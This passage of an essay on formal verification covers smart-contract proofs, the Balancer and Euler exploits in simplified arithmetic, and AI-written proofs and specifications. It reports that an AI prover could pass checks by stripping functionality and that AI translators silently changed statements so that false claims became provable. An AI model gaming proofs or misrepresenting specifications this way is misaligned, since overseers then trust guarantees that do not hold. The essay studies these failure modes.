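The theorems about the algorithm hold for any hash function. But the root reliably identifies a list of deposits only if nobody can find two different lists with the same root, and that is an unproved assumption about SHA-256. The bytecode proofs also assume that the network's computers calculate SHA-256 correctly.

Both bytecode proofs depend on a model of the EVM being correct. Park and colleagues used KEVM, which its developers tested against Ethereum's official test suite. Baek used a different model, which passed all 34,205 of the official test cases that apply to it. Park and colleagues also had to trust the K prover, their specification of the bytecode and the parts of the argument they did by hand. Cassez's proof relies on Dafny and on Z3, the automatic prover that Dafny uses.

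The largest assumption is that the software that reads the deposits works correctly. The contract can't check a depositor's signature, because that would have been too expensive on the EVM, so it accepts deposits with invalid signatures and leaves the check to the beacon chain. If the signature for a new validator is wrong, the ether is lost even though the contract has behaved as specified. The beacon chain's software also determines how much each validator owns and may withdraw, so a bug there could affect all the ether currently staked.

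Cassez, Fuller and Asgaonkar (2021), in *Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain*, used Dafny to examine the Ethereum Foundation's Python reference version of that software. They proved that a large and critical part of it is free of run-time errors, and found several issues. The reference version defines what every node must do, but the proof does not show that the programs running on the nodes follow it correctly.

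## Exchange and lending contracts: what was proved and what was still stolen

Unlike the Ethereum deposit contract, which never pays anyone, exchange and lending contracts routinely pay strangers. A user trades one token for another, or deposits collateral and borrows against it, and the contract calculates the amounts. These contracts usually change more often than the deposit contract and depend more on each other, and their developers rarely have a textbook definition to prove them against. Many developers hire a security firm, which writes a list of rules and uses an automatic tool to check whether the contract follows them.

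A contract that passes such a check can still lose money for three reasons. The list of properties may omit the one the attacker breaks, the developers may change the code after the check, or the check may rest on a wrong model of something outside the contract, such as a price.

### From a rule to a formula

*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) compares SolCMC and the Certora Prover, two prominent verification tools for Solidity contracts. SolCMC comes with the Solidity compiler. The programmer writes assertions into the contract, and the tool tries to show that they hold in every reachable state. The Certora Prover, from the security firm Certora, reads its rules from a separate file in a language called CVL, so an auditor can check a contract without changing its code.

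Take a lending pool that lets users borrow up to 80 percent of the value of their collateral. One basic rule is that no user can push their own account over the limit. Write C(a) for the value of account a's collateral and D(a) for its debt before a call, and C′(a) and D′(a) for the same amounts afterwards:

> For every account a and every successful call that a makes: if D(a) ≤ 0.8 × C(a), then D′(a) ≤ 0.8 × C′(a).

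An engineer would give this to a prover in roughly the following form, with whole numbers because Solidity has no fractions:

```
for any account a, function f and arguments x:
    assume   10 * debt(a) <= 8 * collateral(a)
    call     f(x), with a as the caller
    check    10 * debt(a) <= 8 * collateral(a)
```

The tool combines the contract and the rule into a formula that describes a violation, in which the assumption is true, the code runs, and the check is false. It passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If there are none, the rule holds. If the solver finds some, they form a counterexample. For example, if the borrowing function did not check the limit, the solver might return an account with collateral of 100 and debt of 70 that borrows another 20. Its debt would then be 90, above its limit of 80.

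The rule applies to "any function f", so it covers functions the engineer never thought about, as well as those developers add later if someone reruns the tool.

Engineers also have to check counterexamples, because the Certora Prover starts from any state that satisfies the assumptions, including states the contract could never reach. It might start with a recorded total debt smaller than one user's debt and report a failure that can't happen. The engineer then has to add an invariant that excludes such states. Bartoletti and Lipparini note that telling real violations from spurious ones often takes a lot of manual work. SolCMC tries to construct the whole sequence of transactions that leads to a violation, but in their experiments it managed this for only a small fraction of the violations it reported.

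### Timeouts, loops and outside calls

A solver can also run out of time. Multiplication and division of 256-bit numbers are hard for solvers, and exchange contracts use both constantly. A timeout leaves the rule neither proved nor disproved, so engineers often replace the difficult function with a simpler description, such as "returns some number no larger than its input", and prove the rule using that description. If the description ignores rounding, the proof can miss a rounding error.

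Loops cause a similar problem. The Certora Prover copies the body of a loop a number of times the engineer chooses. Suppose a lending pool adds up a user's collateral token by token and the engineer chooses three copies. The prover normally reports a failure if the loop could need a fourth round. But the engineer can set it to assume that this never happens, and then a "verified" result doesn't cover users with four kinds of collateral.

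Other people's code is often the hardest part to model. A Solidity contract may call another contract whose code is unknown at the time of the proof. A conservative tool has to assume that this code could do anything, which causes many false alarms. The Certora Prover therefore lets users list the possible implementations and checks the contract against each one, so the result holds only if the list is complete.

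Bartoletti and Lipparini give an example in which a tool made an error involving an external call. A simple bank contract records how much ether each user has deposited. When a user withdraws, the contract lowers that user's credit and sends the ether. The property to check is that a withdrawal never changes anyone else's credit. This looks obviously true because the withdrawal function only accesses the caller's entry.

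But sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code. Suppose contract A withdraws 10 ether. When the ether arrives, A calls a second contract, B, which deposits 1 ether in the bank. B's credit rises by 1 before A's withdrawal has finished, so the property is false. SolCMC returned "unknown" with one solver and "false" with another, while the Certora Prover wrongly returned "true".

Nobody loses money in this example, but gaps in the model can cause large losses. The lending rule above takes the value of the collateral as given, and a real pool usually gets it from another contract, a price oracle. If an attacker doubles the reported price, collateral worth 100 counts as 200 and supports a loan of 160. Every call obeys the rule, but the pool loses 60 if the attacker doesn't repay. The 737 MAX had the same kind of gap, since MCAS followed its requirements but acted on a false sensor reading.

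Bartoletti and Lipparini propose a partial remedy, in which a language model writes a complete attack and a test environment runs it. If the attack works, the violation is certain. If the model finds no attack, their tool returns "true?" because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

### Solidity and Move compared

Some of these difficulties come from Solidity itself. Engineers at Meta designed another contract language, Move, with verification in mind, for a planned blockchain called Diem. Move's verifier, the Move Prover, was developed alongside it. The Aptos, Sui and IOTA blockchains later adopted the language.

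In *Formal Verification in Solidity and Move*, Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini (2025) wrote three small contracts in both languages. One is a bank like the one above. Another is a vault that delays withdrawals so that an owner whose key has been stolen can cancel the thief's request. The third takes bets on a future exchange rate. They then formulated 66 properties and tried to state and prove them with the Certora Prover and the Aptos version of the Move Prover.

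The languages differ most in how they represent assets. In Solidity, a user's tokens are a number in a table, and carelessly written transfer code can create new ones, as it did at bZx. In Move, tokens are objects that a program can move, but the compiler prevents it from copying or losing them. In the Move version of the bank, a user's credit consists of the coins themselves, so the bank always holds at least as much as it owes and no separate proof is needed. Proving the same property in Solidity requires reasoning about a sum over an unlimited number of users, which is hard for automatic tools.

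Payments are also simpler to reason about in Move. In Solidity, a receiving contract can refuse a payment or immediately pass it on. The property "once the waiting time has passed, the owner can complete the withdrawal" is therefore true of the Move vault and false of the Solidity one. Calls to other contracts are easier to reason about as well, because Move determines at compile time exactly which code each call will run. For the Solidity bet, users of the Certora Prover had to specify which oracle code to assume before they could prove that a player can't win when the exchange rate is too low.

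Solidity has the advantage over Aptos Move in a few places. For example, a Solidity programmer can mark the vault's owner as immutable, and the compiler then guarantees that it never changes. Aptos Move seems to have no equivalent, so the property needs a proof.

Certora's rule language, on the other hand, can state more than Move's:

| Property | Certora Prover | Move Prover |
|---|---|---|
| The vault is always either idle or waiting to complete a withdrawal | One invariant | One invariant |
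| If a user's own funds fall, that user has just made a deposit | One short rule | A separate specification for each function |
| Right after a withdrawal is completed or cancelled, a second attempt to do either fails | Stated and proved | Apparently not expressible |
| Two deposits have the same effect as one deposit of their sum | Expressible | Apparently not expressible |
| A user with credit at the bank can always reduce it | Apparently not expressible | Apparently not expressible |
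| The betting contract eventually pays out everything | Apparently not expressible | Apparently not expressible |

Specifications for the Move Prover describe a single function or compare the states before and after a single transaction. A CVL rule can run several functions in a row and compare the results of different sequences. The last two properties in the table concern what users can always do and what must eventually happen, and they require more specialised tools, such as Solvent and VeriSolid.

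Auditors mostly use Certora's prover on finished contracts written by others, while Move's developers intended theirs for routine use during programming. In 2022 they reported that it could check all of Diem's Move code in a few minutes, and no change could enter the code base without passing this check. Aptos has since used it to verify its entire layer of system contracts. But Grieskamp, who helped develop the prover and leads the work on Move at Aptos Labs, said in the talk *Is Formal Verification Practical?* (2025) that most uses of it have required specially skilled engineers and tedious detail work.

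### How the Balancer attack worked

Balancer is an exchange that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains. Investors put tokens into a pool and receive pool tokens, which represent shares of the pool. Anyone can swap one of the pool's tokens for another at a price set by a formula. On 3 November 2025, an attacker began to drain Balancer's Composable Stable Pools. These pools hold assets that trade at a known rate, such as ether and a token that stands for staked ether, and they also let users trade the pool token itself.

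Contracts count tokens in tiny units, often 10^18 to a token, and Solidity drops any fraction of a unit. When a user asks for an amount of a token, the pool multiplies that amount by the token's exchange rate and then calculates what the user must pay. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the pool rounded the product down when it should have rounded it up. It therefore charged users for slightly less than they took.

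Suppose one unit of token B is worth 1.1 units of token A. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the pool charges exactly what it thinks the user is taking:

| Units of B taken | True value in A | Price charged | Pool's loss as a share of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9 | 9 | 9% |
| 99 | 108.9 | 108 | 0.8% |
| 999,999 | 1,099,998.9 | 1,099,998 | 0.00008% |

The pool loses less than one unit on any trade, so the error is negligible for trades of normal size. The error is proportionally large on a trade of 9 units, but 9 units are worth far less than a cent. The attacker made money by shrinking the pool to a few units and then using the error to distort the price of pool tokens.

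As BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) explains, that price is roughly the pool's calculated total value divided by the number of pool tokens. Suppose a pool is worth 1,000,000 units and has issued 1,000,000 pool tokens, so that each is worth 1. In simplified form, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker sells 999,980 pool tokens to the pool for assets worth 999,980. This leaves 20 pool tokens in circulation and assets worth 20.
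2. The attacker swaps the remaining assets back and forth, in amounts that lose as much as possible to rounding, until only 10 units of value are left. Each pool token is now worth 0.5.
3. The attacker buys back 999,980 pool tokens at the new price, for 499,990.

The pool loses only 10 units to rounding errors. But the attacker ends up with 500,000 units, and the investors' million pool tokens are worth half as much as before.

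The attacker did not need to own any pool tokens. Balancer settled only the net amounts at the end of a batch of swaps, so the attacker could sell borrowed pool tokens in the first step and return them in the third.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, found that the critical swap in the real attack often took 17 units from a balance of 18. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, 17 units were worth 17.99, but the pool rounded this down to 17. In a transaction that BlockSec analysed, the attacker repeated a sequence of three swaps 25 times. The first swap brought the balance to the right size, the second exploited the rounding, and the third prepared the pool for the next sequence. The attacker's contract had simulated the pool's arithmetic beforehand to find the best amounts.

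Estimates of the loss range from just over $100 million to about $130 million, partly because other exchanges had copied Balancer's code. CertiK, another security firm, attributes about $113 million to Balancer itself and $16.2 million to two of the copies, BEX and Beets. By the time of its analysis, freezes and returned funds had reduced the total to about $96.4 million. ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack* reports that Balancer's team could pause the newest pools, version 6, but not version 5, because the time limit for pausing those had expired.

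### What reviewers had checked at Balancer

The first stable pools did not have this bug because they multiplied amounts only by powers of ten, to adjust for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, which requires no rounding. A comment in the code warned that replacing the scaling function would cause rounding errors. Balancer's developers replaced it to account for exchange rates, in July 2021 for one type of pool and in September 2021 for the type later named Composable Stable Pool, but they did not change the rounding.

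Four firms reviewed parts of Balancer's second version, V2. Balancer's list of audits and the accounts of three of the firms, including Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), show what each review of the pools covered:

| Date | Reviewer | Code examined | Relation to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Central vault, weighted and stable pools | Bug not yet present |
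| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | Central vault, weighted and stable pools | Bug not yet present, but similar rounding problems found |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pool and its arithmetic | New pools with the bug were outside the scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pool and the future Composable Stable Pool | Rounding problem reported with "undetermined severity" |
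| June–September 2022 | Certora, with its prover and by hand | Composable Stable Pool | Bug present but not detected |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pool | Arithmetic library outside the scope |

Only Certora's review in 2022 included a formal proof about the vulnerable pools. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) states that the code was correct with respect to rules that the Balancer and Certora teams had written. The work also uncovered other bugs. In its analysis after the theft, Certora describes two of the properties it had proved:

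- The pool tokens held by all users together never exceed the total supply.
- Nobody can create pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Both properties hold in the example above. The attacker never creates pool tokens from nothing. In the third step, the attacker buys them with real assets but pays too little, and neither property specifies the price of a pool token.

After the theft, Certora named two further properties that would have exposed the bug. The first is that swapping one token for another and back never leaves the user with more than they started with. The second is that no user operation lowers the value of a pool token. In the example, that value falls from 1 to 0.5, which violates the second property. Both properties can be stated without knowing about this attack, and an investor could have asked for the second in plain words.

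So Balancer's main failure was a property that nobody had stated, but stating it in 2022 might not have been enough. Certora had replaced the pool's arithmetic functions with simpler descriptions, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors that add up. When it later verified Balancer V3, the central vault was still too complex for the prover to handle completely. Certora proved the swap-and-return property only for a simplified pool and used tests where it could not produce proofs.

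Finding the rounding error would not have been enough by itself either. Trail of Bits reported it in October 2021 but could not determine whether it was exploitable in the pools as they were then configured. It recommended more fuzzing, which means running the code on large numbers of generated inputs, and it still considers fuzzing the most effective technique for checking such properties, with formal proof as a supplement. Fuzzing, like formal proof, depends on someone specifying the right property to check. Trail of Bits makes fuzzers and Certora makes a prover, so both have a commercial interest in what they advise.

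It is harder to establish exactly which code the 2022 proof covers. Certora names the last source version it ran through the prover, and Balancer lists the report under version 5 of the pool, which the attacker drained. But Balancer also warns that developers changed some contracts after their audits, and it doesn't match the report to particular bytecode. This uncertainty matters little here, because the bug had been in the code for a year before the proof was finished.

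Certora and Trail of Bits both confirmed that V3 did not have the bug. Its designers had simplified the pools, calculated everything to 18 decimal places and explicitly set the rounding direction for every calculation. According to Certora's *Balancer V3*, the code changed so much during the review that the two teams agreed to examine whichever version was the latest from 3 August to 4 September 2024, instead of a fixed one.

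The safer design was not enough to keep the business going. In March 2026, a co-founder announced in *On the Future of Balancer* that Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, would close because the theft had created continuing legal risks. In September, its chief executive, Marcus Hardt, proposed winding down the exchange as well. Harrison (2026) reports in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* that the assets the exchange held had fallen to $58 million from a peak of more than $3 billion in 2021. Hardt admitted that he had underestimated how long the theft would put off users and business partners.

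### Euler: a new function without the old check

Euler, a lending platform on Ethereum, lost about $197 million on 13 March 2023. Its contracts checked a borrower's collateral after operations such as borrowing and withdrawing. An upgrade in 2022 added a function that let users donate part of their deposit to the platform's reserves. The function lowered the user's collateral but did not check whether the rest still covered the debt.

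The attacker profited from giving money away by exploiting liquidation, in which a lending platform lets somebody else take over the debt and collateral of a borrower who is over the limit. The platform offers the collateral at a discount to encourage this. Euler also let users build up a large deposit and an almost equally large debt in the same token.

Suppose an attacker has a deposit of 1,000 and a debt of 950, for a net worth of 50. The attacker donates 250 of the deposit, leaving 750 against the same debt, then uses a second account to liquidate the first at a 20 percent discount. The second account receives the 750 deposit and takes over only 600 of the debt, so it is worth 150. The attacker abandons the first account, which still owes 350 and has no collateral. The attacker has turned 50 into 150 at the expense of the other users.

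The flaw in Euler came from an upgrade that added the donation function. Any review or proof completed before the upgrade applied only to the older code, and its conclusions could still be true of that code. The audit firm Sherlock examined the upgrade in 2022 but missed the flaw, and it later accepted a claim under the cover it had sold to Euler.

Unlike Balancer's bug, Euler's violates the most obvious rule for a lending pool, which is that no user can push their own account over the limit. A donation breaks this rule in a single call, without any subtle arithmetic. Because the rule applies to every function, an engineer would not have had to suspect the donation function in particular. Rerunning the rule after the upgrade would probably have produced a counterexample, if the solver could handle the rest of the contract. The attacker returned nearly all the recoverable money within a few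 weeks, so Euler's users were luckier than Balancer's.

OpenZeppelin draws a similar lesson from Balancer, where its own reviews were too early or too narrow. Brener and colleagues argue that projects should have at least one security partner follow every code change, instead of hiring different firms for separate reviews. They sell that service, but the dates in the table above support their argument. Projects would get part of the same benefit more cheaply by writing rules that a tool can recheck after every change, as Diem's developers did with the Move Prover.

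### An error in MakerDAO's accounting

Rules that apply to every function have also exposed errors before anyone lost money. MakerDAO issues DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, to users who deposit collateral. Its developers summed up the accounting in an invariant they called the Fundamental Equation of DAI:

> DAI in existence = debts of all borrowers + debt that no collateral backs

In 2022, Certora reported that this equation could fail, although the contract had been in use since 2019. The problem involved the function that registers a new type of collateral. For each type, the contract stores a base amount of debt and a rate, and multiplies the two so that interest can accumulate. It treats a type as new if its rate is 0, and registration sets the rate to 1.

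Suppose borrowers have a basic debt of 100 at a rate of 1, and there are 100 DAI. Another function can lower the rate to 0 and reduce the amount of DAI to match, so both sides of the equation become 0. The contract still stores the basic debt of 100. If someone registers the same type of collateral again, the contract treats it as new because its rate is 0, and sets the rate to 1. The debts return to 100 while the amount of DAI stays at 0.

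Only callers authorised by MakerDAO's governance can use these two functions, so an outsider could not have exploited the error, and setting the rate to 0 would have made little sense in practice. A human reviewer could easily dismiss such a sequence as absurd or never think of it, but the solver could find it with only a precise equation to check and every function available to try.

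## Proofs written by AI for 123 open-source libraries

Certora's solver could find the flaw in MakerDAO's accounting because the developers had already written the equation to check. Few open-source libraries have such an exact specification, but many have fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on generated inputs to see if it crashes. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that they had turned fuzz tests from 123 libraries into theorems and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write the proofs.

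Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit software bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works and criticises what it proves.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The tests come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A test for a compression library might look like this:

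```
test(input):
    packed := compress(input)
    result := decompress(packed)
    if result ≠ input:  crash
```

A fuzzer runs this program on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem keep the program but replace the sampling with a theorem:

> The compiled program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system can give, and every memory layout.

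Software generates this statement. A compiler first combines the library and the test into one executable file for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. It also inserts checks on memory accesses and other risky operations. An out-of-bounds read often does no visible harm, because the program receives whatever bytes lie beyond the array. The checks make the program crash instead, so a proof that it never crashes also shows that it never reads out of bounds.

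A tool then combines the executable with Theorem's mathematical description of RISC-V and of Linux processes to generate the theorem, which Claude proves in Rocq. Because the theorem is about machine code, the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct, which was also true of the proof for the Ethereum deposit contract.

If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library, and the tool generates a new theorem about the repaired program for Claude to prove instead. Claude could make the proof easier by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing is the easiest to prove free of crashes. The designers therefore penalise repairs, give Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and log every repair for an audit.

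### The size of the proofs and the bugs they exposed

Lim and colleagues report that Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to 239 tests. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the same total and about 600,000 lines for an executable with 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. One such proof is three times as long as the 2009 proof of seL4, which took about 20 person-years, but establishes far less about its program.

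These proofs cost money to produce, even though nobody has to read them. Lim and colleagues say the cost could still be cut by using fewer tokens per proof (the units of text that a language model processes, not blockchain assets) and by reusing proofs when several libraries share code.

Claude found hundreds of bugs while writing the proofs, some of which had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

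The number of bugs doesn't show that the proofs were necessary to find them. Claude had to study the code closely to attempt a proof, and might have found many of the same bugs by looking for them directly.

### The two-read bug

Each proof covers only what the test does with the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads from a stream of bytes. In simplified notation, its read function is:

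```
read(buffer, length):
    if position ≥ capacity:  return 0
    if length > capacity:    length := capacity
    copy length bytes, starting at data[position], to buffer
    position := position + length
```

The fuzz test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it. The position is 0 during that read, so limiting the length to the capacity is correct. The theorem is true for every input, and the proof succeeds.

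Suppose another program reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time. The second read starts at position 40, where only 24 bytes remain. The function should compare the requested length with those 24 bytes, but it compares it with the full 64. It therefore doesn't shorten the request, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. The proof doesn't cover this case because the test never reads twice.

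Real fuzz tests can be just as narrow. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public. The test behind each proof used, on average, 22.1 percent of the functions the library offers to other programs. The share was 58 percent for the compression library zlib and 6.5 percent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Only two tests used every function, and even those may have called them in a fixed order.

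Their alternative is a test that treats its input as a list of commands, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close". It skips any command that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this test would cover programs that call the library in any legal order. AI agents drafted such tests from the code and documentation of the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The new tests use 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests has revealed new bugs.

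The published example also shows that a careful specification can easily leave out legal behaviour. It calculates the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so it can request 0 to 63 bytes but never 64, the length in the original test. It also allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues count several open streams as legal use.

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. But they released the 29 new tests as challenges, without proofs, which suggests that the move is incomplete. For these, a prover has to find an invariant that holds after any number of calls, instead of following one short sequence. In the example, that invariant is "the position never exceeds the capacity". Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of the program owns each buffer. AI has made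 a certain kind of theorem easy to prove, but it isn't yet clear how far that extends to stronger ones.

### Wrong answers without a crash

Most wrong results don't crash a program. Balancer's contracts ran normally while rounding in the attacker's favour. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes how violations of a program's unwritten rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

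A fuzz test can include some rules of this kind, as the compression test does when it compares the result with the input. But that specification is still weak, because the test would pass and the theorem would be true even if both functions returned their input unchanged and the library compressed nothing.

The project also produced proofs against stronger specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. This specification already existed, as did the one for the deposit contract's Merkle tree.

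Another of the project's programs is an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. A proof shows that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. To check that it had described the right behaviour, the team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

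### The machine assumed in the proofs

Every theorem in the project assumes that Theorem's model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. The model covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. It leaves out faulty hardware and code that the system loads while the program runs.

The proofs cover RISC-V programs with musl, a simpler C library than glibc, the usual one on Linux. Few users run the libraries in this form. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that most people use x86 or Arm processors and load glibc at run time.

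The difference between musl and glibc is large even for trivial functions. musl's function for comparing two strings compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 branches. The version that glibc selected on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. glibc also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl before a simple program reaches its own first line.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began modelling x86 programs in Lean in September 2026. By the end of October they had a proof covering complete runs of a program that includes glibc. The proof assumes one particular processor model and that memory requests to the operating system never fail. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code runs. Like Theorem's model, theirs covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code.

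Verified code can still depend on software that has bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of two bugs in Lean-verified code, one a memory overflow in the C++ runtime and the other an input that could make the program unusable. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, and nobody had written a specification that ruled out the second bug. The same account reports that errors were hard to find, even with the fuzzer and Claude, so the verified code itself did well under testing.

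### Who checks the specification?

Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification much cheaper and therefore much more common. Kleppmann relies on the proof checker to reject a model's invalid proofs, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

The checker gives no such protection against a bad specification. When proofs took years, people spent a long time on the specification, and each failed proof gave them a reason to look at it again. If a model writes both the specification and the proof in one afternoon, people may have no reason to read either.

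In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument for Runtime Verification, the company that verified the deposit contract. They distinguish two things a proof checker can't establish, that the model matches the code and that the theorem states what people want. Runtime Verification sells expertise in both, but the evidence Tolmach and Klaus cite comes from other researchers.

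For the first question, they cite SysMoBench, which tests how well language models describe real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many interacting parts. The SysMoBench team asked Claude to model the code in etcd, a distributed database, that implements Raft, a well-known protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

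A smaller error appeared in a model of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by voting. When a server changes its vote, the real code overwrites the old one, but the model kept both, so a server could appear to support two candidates at once. A proof about that model would describe elections that don't happen in the real system. Specifications written by the leading AI models scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

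FaithformBench addresses the second question by giving AI translators mathematical statements, some of them deliberately false, to express in Lean. One was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45, so a faithful translation would be impossible to prove. An AI translator called Kimina added the condition that x is a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3^x can never equal 5. Because any conclusion follows logically from an impossible assumption, Kimina's version of the false statement could be proved.

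All the specially trained translators in the study made silent changes of this kind, and the ones best at translating true statements made the most. Baek's early theorem about the deposit contract had a similar fault, because it assumed something that was not true of the real network. Engineers can catch many such cases by asking for one concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions.

Tolmach and Klaus cite two further studies. In one, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. In the other, models wrote specifications for programs in Verus, the tool used for the Python interpreter. Some of these specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Lim and colleagues also used an AI judge to check the rules behind their new tests, which makes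 their review by hand more important.

AI-written models can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Claude formalise another Anthropic product, mainly in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. A model that is wrong in places can still lead to a real bug, because a programmer can confirm the bug in the code itself, but there is no such independent check on a claim that no bugs remain.

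Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator between code and model instead of a language model. Engineers can fix a faulty translation rule once, and the fix applies to every program. An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Anthropic and Theorem's method largely avoids mismatches between code and model because a tool generates each theorem directly from the executable, but the theorems' weakness is the tests they start from.

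### The Miden audit and whole-system proofs

The same difficulties arise in some blockchain code, where money is at risk. Miden is a virtual machine that produces a short cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, so that others can check the result without rerunning the program. Each proof covers a single run, not all inputs. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden's core library, written in a new assembly language that had almost no tools.

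AI agents built those tools in the six months the auditors had before the code was ready. They included a decompiler that turns the assembly code into a more readable form and a Lean model of the virtual machine. Trail of Bits used the model to obtain 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in the core library are correct.

The tools also helped uncover a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The library accepted a value from the person running the program without checking it. Programs on such machines often take a value as input when it is hard to compute but easy to check. To divide 17 by 5, for instance, a program can take a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2 and confirm that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. If it doesn't also check that the remainder is smaller than 5, a dishonest user can supply a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7, because 5 × 2 + 7 is also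 17. Tests that supply only correct values would never reveal the missing check.

Dahlgren credits the tools as a group with finding the security problems, so the 95 proofs may not have helped find them. The proofs also apply to the real machine only as far as the Lean model matches it. But the audit shows a practical use for cheap formal models. A security firm could build one for a single client and a language it had never seen before.

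Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has argued for using AI to verify whole systems. The proofs about the deposit contract, for example, do not cover the beacon chain's software. Proofs of both programs would help most if they used the same description of a deposit, leaving no gap between them.

The Ethereum Foundation is working towards this for virtual machines like Miden. Its verification project uses tools to translate production Rust code into Lean and AI provers to complete the proofs, which is close to what Tolmach and Klaus recommend. One such machine, SP1, already has proofs about its RISC-V instructions. According to the Ethereum Foundation, these proofs show that if a recorded run satisfies SP1's equations, the machine executed the instruction correctly. They don't show the converse, so SP1 might still fail to produce a valid record of a correct run. That could prevent a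 user from completing a legitimate transaction, but it wouldn't let anyone steal by using a false one.

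## Why formal verification is still rare

The six cases described so far differ widely in size, in effort and in who wanted the proof:

| Case | Code | Property proved | Effort | Who required or paid for it | How often the code changes | What lay outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus flight software | 3,315 C functions in three products | Each function meets its own contract | About 60 developers; hours not published | Airbus, to replace unit tests | With new releases | High-level requirements, interaction between functions, hardware |
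| Métro line 14 | 86,000 lines of Ada | The code follows a model that preserves its safety invariants | 7.1 person-months for the interactive proofs alone | RATP, as the customer | Not at all between 1998 and its replacement | Timing, hardware, position estimates, track data |
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness, later also integrity and confidentiality | 20.5 person-years for functional correctness | A research institute and a university | Regularly | Hardware, boot code, use of several cores |
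| Ethereum deposit contract | About 100 lines of source code | The contract computes the right Merkle root | 7 person-weeks | Ethereum Foundation | Never since its release | The beacon chain's software |
| Balancer's stable pools | One type of pool | Selected rules, such as a limit on the number of pool tokens | A review lasting about four months | Balancer, by choice | Often | The price of a pool token, exact rounding |
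| Open-source libraries | 239 tests of 123 libraries | The test never crashes on inputs below 64 MB | 180 million lines of proof written by AI; cost not published | Anthropic and Theorem | Varies | Functions the test doesn't call, most wrong answers |

The figures for effort aren't directly comparable. The one for line 14, for example, leaves out the work of writing the model.

The first four projects kept their individual proofs manageable. The deposit contract is short, and seL4's designers moved as much as they could out of the kernel. Airbus's programs are much larger, but its engineers prove one function at a time. Line 14's software repeats a single task in a fixed cycle. The code's purpose was also stable in each case, so the specification stayed useful.

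The other two fit this pattern less well, and their proofs establish less. Balancer's pools had no standard definition, and their code kept changing. Anthropic and Theorem worked with existing libraries, but took the specifications from fuzz tests that use only part of each library.

All six cases ended in a completed proof, so they can show which conditions help, but not how many projects with the same advantages never attempted one.

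### Certifying authorities and voluntary audits

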